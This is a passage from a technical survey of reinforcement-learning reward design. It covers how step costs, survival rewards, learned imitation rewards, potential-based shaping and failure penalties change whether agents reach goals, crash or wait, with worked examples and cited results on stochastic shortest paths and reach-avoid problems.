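A higher cost can make failure the best choice. Suppose the short route is closed, but the agent can crash on purpose in one step. Crashing is worth −c, which beats the long route if c > 0.98/19 ≈ 0.052. At c = 0.06, the long route is worth −0.22 and crashing −0.06. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that in tasks with several ways to end an episode, a heavy penalty can steer the agent to the nearest ending instead of the goal.

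Step costs also penalize some failures more than others. They stop after a crash but continue for as long as an agent circles a roundabout. Without discounting, a route that succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise leaves the agent circling forever has an expected return of minus infinity, which is worse than the return from crashing deliberately.

### Paying for survival

Now suppose the agent receives b for every step that leaves the run still going. Without discounting, any positive b makes waiting infinitely valuable. With a discount factor γ below 1, waiting is worth b/(1 − γ). A route that ends on step k and succeeds with probability p is worth

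b(1 − γᵏ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) + γᵏ⁻¹p.

Waiting is therefore better by γᵏ⁻¹(b/(1 − γ) − p), which is positive exactly when b/(1 − γ) exceeds p, regardless of the route's length. At γ = 0.99, a survival reward above 0.0098 keeps the agent at the start forever, and at γ = 0.999 the threshold is 0.00098.

A smaller survival reward can help by accident. At γ = 0.99, discounting alone favours the short route, but any b between about 0.0052 and 0.0098 makes the long route best, because the rewards collected along the way make up for the later arrival. A designer would already have to know the success probabilities to choose a value in that range deliberately.

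The formula also shows that, with any constant step reward b, the learner ranks policies as if steps gave no reward and every ending, good or bad, gave an extra −b/(1 − γ). For a step cost, b is negative, so this extra amount is a bonus. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 0.01 per step is equivalent to a bonus of about 1 for ending the run, which makes crashing worth as much as the original reward for reaching the goal.

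*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes the same bias in standard learning algorithms and proposes deliberately underestimating the value after termination, whether rewards are positive or negative. This discourages the agent from ending an episode early, but if it were also applied at the goal, it would discourage the agent from reaching it.

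### Learned rewards with a fixed sign

In adversarial imitation learning, the sign of the step reward can come from a formula chosen without considering how episodes end. The agent learns from recordings of an expert, without a task reward. A classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. It outputs D, the estimated probability that an action in a given state came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D.

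Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the usual algorithms implicitly assign zero reward to every step after an episode ends. The first formula therefore encourages the agent to prolong episodes and the second encourages it to end them early, regardless of what the expert did.

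Their example has two states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A second agent goes back to the first state once before finishing. With the reward −log(1 − D), a fully trained discriminator gives 0.69 for the step from the first state to the second, 1.10 for the step into the goal and about 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. At γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 1.78 and the second agent's is 2.44, because the second agent collects the first reward twice. The expert's return is higher only when γ is below about 0.73.

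The bias can raise an agent's score on tasks that reward survival. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose real task rewards it for staying upright, using a discriminator that had learned nothing. It output 0.5 everywhere, so every step earned the same positive reward. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward contains any information about the expert.

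The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another. The researchers gave it 600 human demonstrations, but it failed completely without special treatment of the end of an episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by letting the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state too. If the expert's episodes end and the agent's don't, the absorbing state is associated with the expert and earns a high reward. The return after an episode's last ordinary reward is then γr/(1 − γ) instead of 0, where r is the learned reward for the absorbing state. They found that inserting this formula directly was much less stable than letting the agent learn the value step by step. *LS-IQ* (2023) uses a closed formula, but fixes r at the highest possible reward for the expert's absorbing states and the lowest for the agent's.

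Another response was to use a reward that can take either sign. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias and argues that such rewards overcome both. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives R for every expert action and −R for every other action. An agent that loops or quits early then earns less than one that imitates the expert. This argument is about the best policy, but a learner starts with a bad one. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents commonly learn to end the episode sooner instead of imitating.

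*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) tested rewards restricted to one sign. Positive rewards were enough for Hopper but not for a two-legged walker, and negative rewards worked for a robot arm lifting an object but not for a harder assembly task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes shifting learned rewards until all of them are negative, for tasks in which success ends the episode. If a crash also ends the episode, this shift brings back the incentive to crash on purpose.

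Rewards learned from human preferences can also encourage an agent to keep looping instead of reaching the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines loops, which are stretches of behaviour that start and end in the same state. If a loop has a positive total reward, an agent that doesn't discount future rewards gains by repeating it forever. In 1,080 training runs, a rule based on the highest total reward of any loop and on whether the optimal policy terminates was highly predictive of which of two learning methods did better.

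### Guiding the agent with a potential

Step rewards can also guide an agent that would otherwise rarely find the goal, but they can fail. In a well-known example from 1998, quoted in University of Toronto lecture slides, researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode around the start in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

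Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of guidance that avoids such circles in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close s is to the goal. The agent then receives an extra reward on every step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping adds a reward equal to the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state. If the potential is higher nearer the goal, an agent riding a bicycle earns a reward for riding towards the goal and loses it for riding away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this addition preserves the optimal policy and that, without further assumptions about the MDP, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to do so.

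The guarantee can fail when episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards of an episode that stops in state s_N after N steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The last term is the same for every policy from a given start, but γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where and when the run ends. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two endings. One has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the other has reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99.

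If the run continued in the absorbing state, with γ below 1, the shaping reward would be γΦ − Φ on every step. The discounted sum of these rewards is −Φ, which cancels the leftover potential. Stopping the episode removes these steps, so the potential remains. Fixing the crash state's value at 0 after shaping therefore has the same effect as fixing it at Φ(crash) in the original problem.

With a distance-based potential, this can reverse the learner's choice of route. Let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal, and let γ be 1. One route succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends in a ditch beside the start, 20 steps from the goal. Another succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a hole one step from the goal. Apart from the starting potential, which is the same for both, the first route is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 20 = −5.3 and the second 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. The learner prefers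 the second because it fails closer to the goal.

Setting the potential to 0 in every absorbing state restores the values 0.7 and 0.5. Grześ requires a potential of 0 wherever an episode stops, even if a time limit stops it, but the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. An earlier proposal dropped the extra reward on the last step only. That leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the return, so the same error can occur one step earlier. Giving every ending the same non-zero potential doesn't work if γ is below 1, because a positive potential rewards ending early and a negative one rewards ending late.

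The correct rule can appear to reward failure. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives an example in which an agent must deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is −0.9 before the agent has the coffee. Breaking a decoration ends the episode, so it earns an extra reward of 0.9, which seems to encourage breakage. But an agent that stands still earns an extra 0.09 on every step, which adds up to 0.9 after discounting, and an agent that delivers the coffee earns 0.9 plus the discounted task reward. Every run from that state receives the same total extra reward of 0.9, so the ranking is unchanged.

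*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) objects that the rule weakens the guidance. If only the goal has a reward, all finite runs that miss it have the same return, however close they came, so the returns give exploration no lasting direction. Its method deliberately keeps non-zero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

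Shaping with zero terminal potentials can still help early in learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) equates it with starting the learner's value estimates at the potential instead of at 0. These initial estimates guide the learner, and experience gradually corrects them. A learned potential may not be 0 in absorbing states, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the designer must impose this condition explicitly.

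### Shortest paths under uncertainty

Planning research usually defines the problem in terms of costs. Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common set-up, in which the goal is absorbing and has zero cost, while other steps have a small cost. The standard model of this kind is the stochastic shortest path problem, where the agent minimises the expected total cost of reaching the goal.

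The model makes two assumptions, which Kolobov and colleagues state as follows:

- At least one policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state.
- Any policy that lacks this certainty from some state has infinite expected cost there.

Under these assumptions, the agent has no reason to stop short of the goal, because stopping costs more than any finite path to it. Value iteration also converges to the optimal costs from any starting values.

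The running example violates the first assumption because the agent can crash on every route. If the agent keeps incurring a cost of 1 per step after a crash, all three policies have infinite expected cost, so the objective cannot rank them.

The problem is milder when the agent can avoid dead ends from a known start. Suppose we add a third route that takes 50 steps and never fails. Taking it is the best policy, with a finite expected cost of 50. Ordinary value iteration still doesn't converge, because it updates every state and the estimated cost of the crash keeps growing. Kolobov and colleagues show that heuristic search can solve the problem because it updates only states that currently promising policies can reach. As the estimated cost of the dead ends rises, the search stops favoring policies that lead to them. Some existing search algorithms need a small change so that they don't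 keep updating the dead ends before moving on to other states.

### A finite price for failure

When the agent cannot avoid the risk, one remedy is to charge a fixed price D for a dead end and stop the run there. Kolobov and colleagues point out a paradox in this rule. Suppose the only action in a state reaches the goal with probability e, leads to a dead end otherwise and costs e(D + 1). The expected cost of that state is

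e(D + 1) + (1 − e)D = D + e.

The state therefore has a higher expected cost than a dead end, even though the agent can still reach the goal from it. Kolobov and colleagues add that raising D does not help, which is true here because the action's cost rises with D. If the action's cost is fixed, a large enough D removes the paradox. For example, if the action costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.1, the state's expected cost is 9.1 when D is 9, which is more than D, but 18.1 when D is 19, which is less.

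Their solution is to let the agent give up anywhere by paying D. No state can then cost more than D, and the Bellman equation becomes

J(s) = min{D, minₐ [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]},

where J(s) is the lowest expected cost from s and C(s, a) is the cost of action a. Giving up works like an extra action that leads to the goal at price D. Every state now has a certain way to finish, so the problem is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem and the existing algorithms apply. The planner does not need a list of dead ends, because the updates raise their costs to D.

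With a cost of 1 per step, the options at the start of the running example are as follows.

| Option | Expected cost | Best for |
|---|---|---|
| Give up at once | D | D below about 1.1 |
| Short route | 1 + 0.1D | D between about 1.1 and 237.5 |
| Long route | 20 + 0.02D | D above 237.5 |

The threshold of 237.5 is the reciprocal of the earlier step-cost threshold, because rewards of −1 per step and −237.5 for failure rank the two routes the same way as rewards of 1 for the goal and −1/237.5 ≈ −0.0042 per step.

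Kolobov and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists. For every D above it, the policies with the lowest expected cost are exactly those that reach the goal at the lowest expected cost among the policies most likely to reach it. At or below the threshold, a policy's expected cost may be a poor guide to its risk of failure. In their example, one action costs 3 and always succeeds, while another costs 1 and succeeds half the time. At D = 4 both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner could return either.

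### Probability first, cost second

The other remedy assigns failure an infinite cost, as in the example of the climbers on Everest. Since every policy then has infinite expected cost, Kolobov and colleagues compare policies by their probability of reaching the goal and break ties by the average cost of successful runs.

Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Calculate P*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state s, with a method that handles end components.
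2. Remove the dead ends and every action that does not achieve P*.
3. Replace each remaining transition probability P(s′ | s, a) with P(s′ | s, a) P*(s′)/P*(s).
4. Solve the result as a stochastic shortest path problem.

The third step gives the probability of each transition in a run that eventually succeeds. In the worked chain with states a and b, the success probabilities are 0.625 and 0.65. A step from a to b has probability 0.5 over all runs, but 0.5 × 0.65/0.625 = 0.52 over successful ones, and the probability of a step from a to the goal rises from 0.3 to 0.48. Transitions into the failure region have probability 0. The expected number of steps from a is then 1.9, which matches the average for successful runs from path abstraction.

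At the start of the running example, waiting ties with the long route on probability, so the second step keeps both. The fourth step then rules out waiting, because each wait adds 1 to the cost.

An agent that gives strict priority to the probability of success would choose a journey of 1,000 hours over one of a single hour to raise that probability from 0.9799 to 0.98. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* calls such policies potentially too conservative and minimises cost among policies whose failure probability is at most a chosen limit. One of its two cost measures also includes the cost that failed runs build up before the goal becomes unreachable.

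The best policy under such a limit may have to randomise. With a limit of 5%, the short route is too risky and the long route is safer than necessary. An agent that takes the long route with probability 0.625 and the short route with probability 0.375 fails exactly 5% of the time and needs 12.9 steps on average, compared with 20 if it always takes the long route.

### How the two remedies performed

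Kolobov and colleagues compared the remedies on 21 problems from two planning competitions. Six involved stacking blocks that may explode and 15 came from a driving domain. Most had dead ends that no policy could avoid with certainty. The researchers inspected each problem and chose a penalty, D, that seemed reasonable. D = 500 produced a policy that was optimal under both criteria on all 21 problems, and the finite-penalty method was at least ten times faster.

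The difference was largest when the agent could reach the goal with certainty. In that case the probability-first method starts from the correct value, 1 everywhere, but has to build a graph of every reachable state and every action to confirm it. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm avoids this work by assuming that some route reaches the goal with certainty.

When the researchers repeated the test with a dead-end penalty D of 500 million, the running time of the finite-penalty method changed by a factor of at most 1.5. A high penalty can slow the method because, if a dead end starts with an estimated cost of 0 and each update adds 1, the estimate needs D updates to reach D. Their planner avoided most of these updates by using heuristics that recognised most dead ends and set their cost to D immediately. When the researchers switched the heuristics off, the running time rose by orders of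 magnitude.

These results support trying a large finite penalty first, at least on problems like the 21 tested. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled method for choosing the penalty, although they report that a suitable value is usually easy to guess from the problem.

### Counting failed runs as zero

Under the zero convention, which Hartmanns and Modderman use for expected rewards, a run that never reaches the goal contributes zero. If the same convention is applied to costs, a failed run has zero cost. The table compares this convention with the other two common ones in the running example, with a cost of 1 per step and no cost after a crash.

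| Cost of a run that misses the goal | Long route | Short route | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 19.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Infinity | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| What the run itself accumulates | 20 | 1 | ∞ |

An agent that minimised cost under the zero convention would wait forever, but the convention is still useful for measuring a policy already chosen. For example, dividing 19.6 by the success probability of 0.98 gives 20, the average length of a successful run on the long route.

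With survival rewards, the convention means that waiting forever earns nothing, because that run never reaches the goal. But without discounting, an agent can wait a million steps, collect b on each one and then take the long route, keeping the total with probability 0.98. A longer wait is always better, so no policy is optimal.

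## Choosing the size of a failure penalty

Suppose the agent in the running example receives 1 for reaching the goal and −k for entering the crash state, with no step costs and no discounting. The value of a policy is then

P(goal) − k · P(crash).

When the failure penalty k is 0, crashing and waiting forever have the same value. Any positive k gives waiting a higher value than crashing, although neither reaches the goal.

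| Penalty k | Long route | Short route | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.58 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 60 | −0.22 | −5.1 | 0 |

The long route's value exceeds the short route's by 0.08(1 + k), so a larger penalty k widens the gap. But the short route becomes worse than waiting when k exceeds 9, and the long route does when k exceeds 49, so above 49 the best policy is to wait.

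In general, a route that reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise crashes is worth p − k(1 − p), which is better than waiting only if

k < p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds of success. It is 49 for a route that succeeds 98% of the time, 1 for a route that succeeds half the time, and about 0.03 for a task with a 3% chance of success. On that last task, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to make the agent give up. In cost-based planning, a large failure penalty does not have this effect, because giving up is penalized as much as reaching a dead end.

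During learning, the relevant odds are those of the agent's current policy. Suppose the agent still makes mistakes on the long route and succeeds only 60% of the time. With k = 2, its attempts are worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, so a learner that acts on this estimate stops attempting the route, even though it would have been worth 0.94 with practice.

A penalty can also offset the effect of discounting. At γ = 0.99, the goal-only reward makes the short route best, but any k between about 1.08 and 49 makes the long route best. As with survival rewards, the designer has to know the success probabilities to find this range.

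### Avoiding failure first, collecting reward second

Some designers want the agent to collect as much reward as it can without ever failing. A walking robot, for example, should move as fast as possible but never fall. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large a penalty this aim requires when transitions are deterministic.

The engineer first lists the unsafe states. Some other states are irrecoverable, meaning that every sequence of actions from them leads to an unsafe state. For example, a car may be too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. The engineer does not have to list these states, but failure must follow within H steps of entering one. All remaining states are safe.

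Unsafe states are absorbing, and the agent receives −k on every step it spends there, forever. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, an optimal policy never leaves the safe states as long as

k > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The proof compares two actions available in a safe state:

1. An action that leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state earns at most r_max for H steps and −k on every step after that. Its value is at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − kγᴴ]/(1 − γ).
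2. An action that leads to a safe state lets the agent stay safe forever and earn at least r_min on every step. Its value is at least r_min/(1 − γ).
3. The second value exceeds the first whenever k satisfies the condition above.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, k must exceed about 0.106. This is enough because the agent receives the penalty at every step after failing, for a total of about 10.6. Discounting over ten steps reduces that total to 9.6, the most the agent could have collected before failing. If failure can take 500 steps, k must exceed 151 and the total penalty must exceed 15,000.

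The learning algorithm isn't given the transitions, so it trains several neural networks to predict them. It simulates short runs from states the agent has visited and calculates k from the smallest and largest rewards observed so far. It fixes the value of every unsafe state at −k/(1 − γ) instead of 0.

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated robots. They used γ = 0.99, simulated runs of ten steps and five repetitions per method. They removed the usual survival bonus from the rewards because the bonus alone would have discouraged falls. The algorithm's returns were similar to or better than those of four safe-learning methods that do not predict transitions, and it had a fraction of their safety violations. When the researchers fixed k by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

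Random transitions make the penalty harder to choose because even the safer action can lead to failure, so the penalty lowers the value of both the safer and the riskier action. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action counts as safe if its best continuation fails with probability below p. Any other action must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, a sufficient penalty exists only if qγᴴ is greater than p, yet they state that q cannot exceed p. The extension therefore works only if a clear gap between safe and unsafe actions allows a larger q. For example, with p = 0.1, q = 0.9, H = 10 and γ = 0.99, k would have to exceed about 0.26.

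### Why a larger penalty can be harmless

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for a one-off penalty on entering a failure state. A state is viable if some policy can avoid failure from it forever. The theorem assumes deterministic transitions, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1 and a fixed limit on how long failure can take from a state that is not viable. Under these assumptions, if the penalty is above some finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure from all viable states and earns the most reward possible while doing so.

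Every run from a state that is not viable incurs the penalty within a fixed time, so the state's value falls without limit as the penalty grows. The value of a viable state cannot fall below the return of the best safe policy from that state, because that policy never incurs the penalty. Once the penalty is large enough, leaving the viable states is always worse than staying in them. Raising the penalty further changes only the values of states that the optimal policy never visits from a viable start.

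The threshold can be large if failure is slow. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, a robot drives on a shelf and receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it receives +1 per unit of time while it falls and the penalty when it hits the ground. The far end is 5 time units from the near edge, and discounting reduces rewards by a factor of e ≈ 2.72 per time unit. The penalty must exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 time unit, 39 if it takes 3, and 295 if it takes 5.

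Weakening the discounting lowers the threshold at first, then raises it. Suppose the fall takes 1 time unit. If rewards shrink by a factor of e every 2 units, the threshold drops slightly to 4.3. If they take 10 units to shrink by that factor, it rises to 5.4, because the costs of driving to the far end count for more.

The right size for the penalty also depends on the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues calculated penalty thresholds for a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They used a 401 by 301 grid of positions and velocities and a discount factor of 0.6.

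| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the stable orbit, 0 elsewhere | Any positive number |
| 1 near the right distance, at any speed | 111 |
| Costs for high speed and for using the thruster | 136 |

The first reward is goal-only, and the satellite can reach the stable orbit from every viable state, so the optimal policy avoids failure even without a penalty. The second also rewards satellites that are moving too fast and pass through the right distance on their way to failure. Under the third, the satellite loses reward by staying safe. The heavy discount increases the required penalty, because at γ = 0.6 a penalty nine steps away counts for only about a hundredth of its size.

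Massiani and colleagues warn that the theorem may not hold for neural networks, because their shared parameters link the values of viable and unviable states. They also note that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

### When no policy is completely safe

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a sufficient penalty when the agent cannot rule out failure. They do not discount rewards, and they consider only policies that reach an absorbing state with probability 1, which excludes waiting forever. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

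The penalty depends on two properties of the MDP. The diameter D is the longest expected time to reach an absorbing state, from any state and under any policy considered. The controllability C is the smallest difference in risk between any two policies, measured at the state where those two differ most. This definition only makes sense for policies that differ in risk, because two equally risky policies would make C zero.

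If ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the optimal policies are safe when the reward for entering an unsafe state is below

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C}.

The second term comes from comparing the most an agent could gain from taking risks with the least it would lose. A riskier policy can increase the ordinary rewards by at most (R_max − R_min)D, but it raises the probability of failure by at least C, so a penalty of k adds an expected loss of at least kC. The loss is larger than the gain if k exceeds (R_max − R_min)D/C.

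Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the rewards, but the running example contradicts this. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.001 for every step, so that waiting forever gives a total reward of −∞. The rewards span a range of 1, with D = 20 and C = 0.98 − 0.9 = 0.08, so the formula gives a penalty of −250. Even with no penalty, however, the long route has the higher expected total reward, 0.96 compared with 0.899.

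The formula is nearly exact for the least favourable rewards in a range of the same width. If waiting and every step of the long route give a reward of −1 while every step of the short route gives 0, the long route is better only when the penalty exceeds 249.75. A designer who knows the reward function can therefore often use a much smaller penalty than one who must guard against every possible reward.

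An agent cannot easily measure D or C from experience, so the practical algorithm bases the penalty on the difference between the agent's lowest and highest value estimates. This amounts to assuming C = 1. In a random environment, accidents lower the value estimates and so increase the penalty. The penalty grows without limit if the agent keeps visiting a state from which failure is certain, because each new penalty lowers that state's value.

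Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method on a grid with a pool of lava. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one with probability 0.25. Each of 70 runs lasted 10,000 episodes. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when random actions became more frequent.

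In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode. Over ten runs, an ordinary learning algorithm and two algorithms designed to keep collisions at zero still had high failure rates. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures but also lowered the average return, partly because the robot received reward for moving towards the goal and safer routes were less direct.

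### When a larger penalty does harm

In the running example, a penalty above 49 makes waiting the optimal policy, so the agent never reaches the goal. This is consistent with the theorem by Massiani and colleagues, in which a larger penalty is harmless, because the theorem concerns the best policy among those that avoid failure. Waiting is the only policy in the example that never crashes, so it is also the best of those. A penalty above 49 therefore suits a designer who cannot accept a single crash, but not one who wants the highest chance of success.

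A larger penalty can do harm only if the policy the designer wants sometimes fails. If that policy never fails, raising the penalty lowers only the values of other policies. But the policy with the highest chance of success usually carries some risk of failure, so a larger penalty lowers its value too, while the value of doing nothing stays at 0.

Large penalties don't lower the chance of success if, under every policy, each run ends either at the goal or in a failure state with the same penalty, because all failure regions then have the same value. The setting of Nangue Tasse and colleagues meets this condition if the goal is the only safe place for a run to end. If a run can also end at a safe exit that doesn't count as success, a large penalty can make the agent take the exit instead of trying for the goal.

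### A separate limit on failure

A designer can specify the desired success and the acceptable risk of failure separately. In a probabilistic reach-avoid problem, the agent maximises the probability of reaching the goal before a failure state, subject to a limit on the probability of ever entering a failure state.

Suppose the limit in the running example is 1%. Both routes are too risky, and so is any mix of them. Waiting before leaving does not help, because the agent still leaves eventually and crashes in at least 2% of runs. Among stationary policies, which use the same action probabilities every time the agent is in a given state, only waiting forever satisfies the limit.

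An agent can do better by flipping a fair coin once, then taking the long route on heads and waiting forever on tails. It crashes in exactly 1% of runs and reaches the goal in 49%.

*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) proves that the advantage of non-stationary policies over stationary ones can be arbitrarily close to 1. In its example, the agent can wait at the start or make an attempt. Each attempt ends the run with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent at the start. When the run ends, it ends in failure with probability β and at the goal otherwise.

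Let β be 0.01 and the limit on failure 0.0099. A stationary policy that makes attempts with any positive probability eventually succeeds or fails, and it fails with probability 0.01, which is just over the limit. The only permitted stationary policy is therefore to wait forever, with no chance of success. Suppose instead that an agent chooses once, at random, between making attempts until it succeeds or fails and waiting forever. If it chooses to make attempts with probability 0.99, it fails with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which is within the limit, and succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

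The agent does not have to remember its initial decision if it has a clock. It can achieve the same probabilities by attempting with probability 0.99 on the first step and gradually lowering that probability to about 0.34 after 50 steps and 0.003 after 100. At each step, the probability equals the share of the first agent's runs still at the start in which it would be making attempts. Attempts become rare quickly enough that 1% of runs never leave the start.

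### What a single penalty cannot select

No fixed penalty reliably produces such a policy. If the agent in the running example takes the long route with probability h and otherwise waits forever, its value is h(0.98 − 0.02k). When k is below 49, the best choice is h = 1, and the agent crashes too often. When k is above 49, the best choice is h = 0, and the agent never reaches the goal. At k = 49 every h has the same value, so the learner has no reason to choose 0.5. An algorithm that raises the penalty during training when crashes exceed the limit, and lowers it otherwise, could keep switching between h = 0 and h = 1.

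Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a small example. For a certain limit on risk, the best permitted policy is optimal only when the penalty is 10. But at that penalty every other policy is also optimal, including one that always fails. They conclude that penalties alone are unsuitable when the designer allows some risk.

Omidi and colleagues instead keep two separate average rewards, one for time spent at the goal and one for time spent outside the failure states. The goal and failure sets are both absorbing, so these averages equal the probability of success and the probability of never failing. A linear program maximises the probability of success while keeping the probability of never failing above its limit. Its solution defines two stationary policies and a rule for switching once, at a random time, from the first policy to the second. The agent needs only one extra bit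 of memory, to record whether it has switched.

In a model with six states and a failure limit of 15%, the first policy succeeds in 59% of runs but fails in about 19%. The second fails in 4% and succeeds in 38%. Switching between them at random gives a success rate of 54% and a failure rate of exactly 15%.

In a larger test, a ship must reach a port in random wind without hitting an island or the river banks. It can also anchor safely forever in a patch of shallow water. The best policies under three limits had the following outcomes.

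| Limit on failure | Reaches the port | Anchors forever | Hits the island or a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.05 |
| 15% | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.15 |
| 35% | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

Under the loosest limit, the ship maximises its chance of reaching the port. With a penalty of 2 for hitting the island or a bank, this policy would have a value of 0.007, compared with 0.101 for the policy under the 15% limit. A learner with this penalty would therefore reject the policy that reaches the port most often, even though the penalty is only twice the reward for arriving.

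Omidi and colleagues also compared switching with a stationary policy built from the same linear program solution. Switching increased the chance of reaching the port at nine of the twelve limits they tested, by between 0.27% and 15.96%. The largest increase was from 0.138 to 0.160. These gains are far smaller than in the three-state example, and a different stationary policy might have made them smaller still. The guarantees apply only to the finite grid model of the river, whose transition probabilities the researchers estimated from 100 samples per state and action.

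### Values based on the worst or best moment

The size of a failure penalty matters because an ordinary return is a sum of rewards, so enough reward can compensate for a crash. Another approach defines the value of a run by its best or worst moment. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, describe several such values for deterministic transitions.

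The designer chooses a function r(s) that is positive only at the goal and a function q(s) that is positive only outside the failure states. Both can measure distance. The reach-avoid value of a run is

max over t of min{r(sₜ), the lowest q up to time t}.

The value of a run is positive exactly when the run reaches the goal without entering a failure state first. If r takes the values −3, −1 and 2 along a run and q takes the values 4, 1 and 3, the value of the run is 1. If the middle value of q were −2 instead, the run would pass through a failure state and its value would be −2, however high r was at the goal.

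For the best policy, the value satisfies a Bellman equation with minima and maxima in place of sums:

V(s) = min{max{maxₐ V(s′), r(s)}, q(s)}.

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. This equation has the same problem with waiting as the undiscounted reachability equation. If the agent can stay in s, any V(s) from r(s) to q(s) satisfies the equation, provided no other action leads to a higher value.

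Sharpless and colleagues describe a discounted version, which has a unique solution:

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{r(s), q(s)} + γ min{max{maxₐ V(s′), r(s)}, q(s)}.

The solution approaches the correct value as γ approaches 1, but for a fixed γ it can have the wrong sign. Suppose r is 1 at an absorbing goal and −1 elsewhere, and q is 1 everywhere. A state n steps from the goal then has value 2γⁿ − 1. At γ = 0.99, this is negative for n ≥ 69, which wrongly implies that the agent cannot reach the goal from there.

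Some of the problems of penalties return when transitions are random. If r and q take only the values 1 and −1, the average value over many runs is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of reaching the goal without failing first, so maximising the average also maximises p. But if r and q measure distances, the average also depends on how badly the failed runs went, so a policy with a lower chance of success can have a higher value.

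The reach-avoid value does not depend on what happens after the agent reaches the goal. If the agent can leave the goal and must still avoid failure afterwards, Sharpless and colleagues use the smaller of the best r and the worst q over the whole run. The best action can then depend on the past. In their example, a robot should cross a minor hazard if it still has to reach its target, but avoid the hazard if it has already reached the target. They therefore add the best r and the worst q so far to the state. This is unnecessary if the run stops at an absorbing goal.

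## Learning reachability values from samples

A learner without a model sees only which next state followed each action it tried. One sample can prove that a transition is possible, but no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. This matters for reachability because adding a very rare exit to a region with no exit can raise its value from 0 to 1.

### What a finite sample cannot rule out

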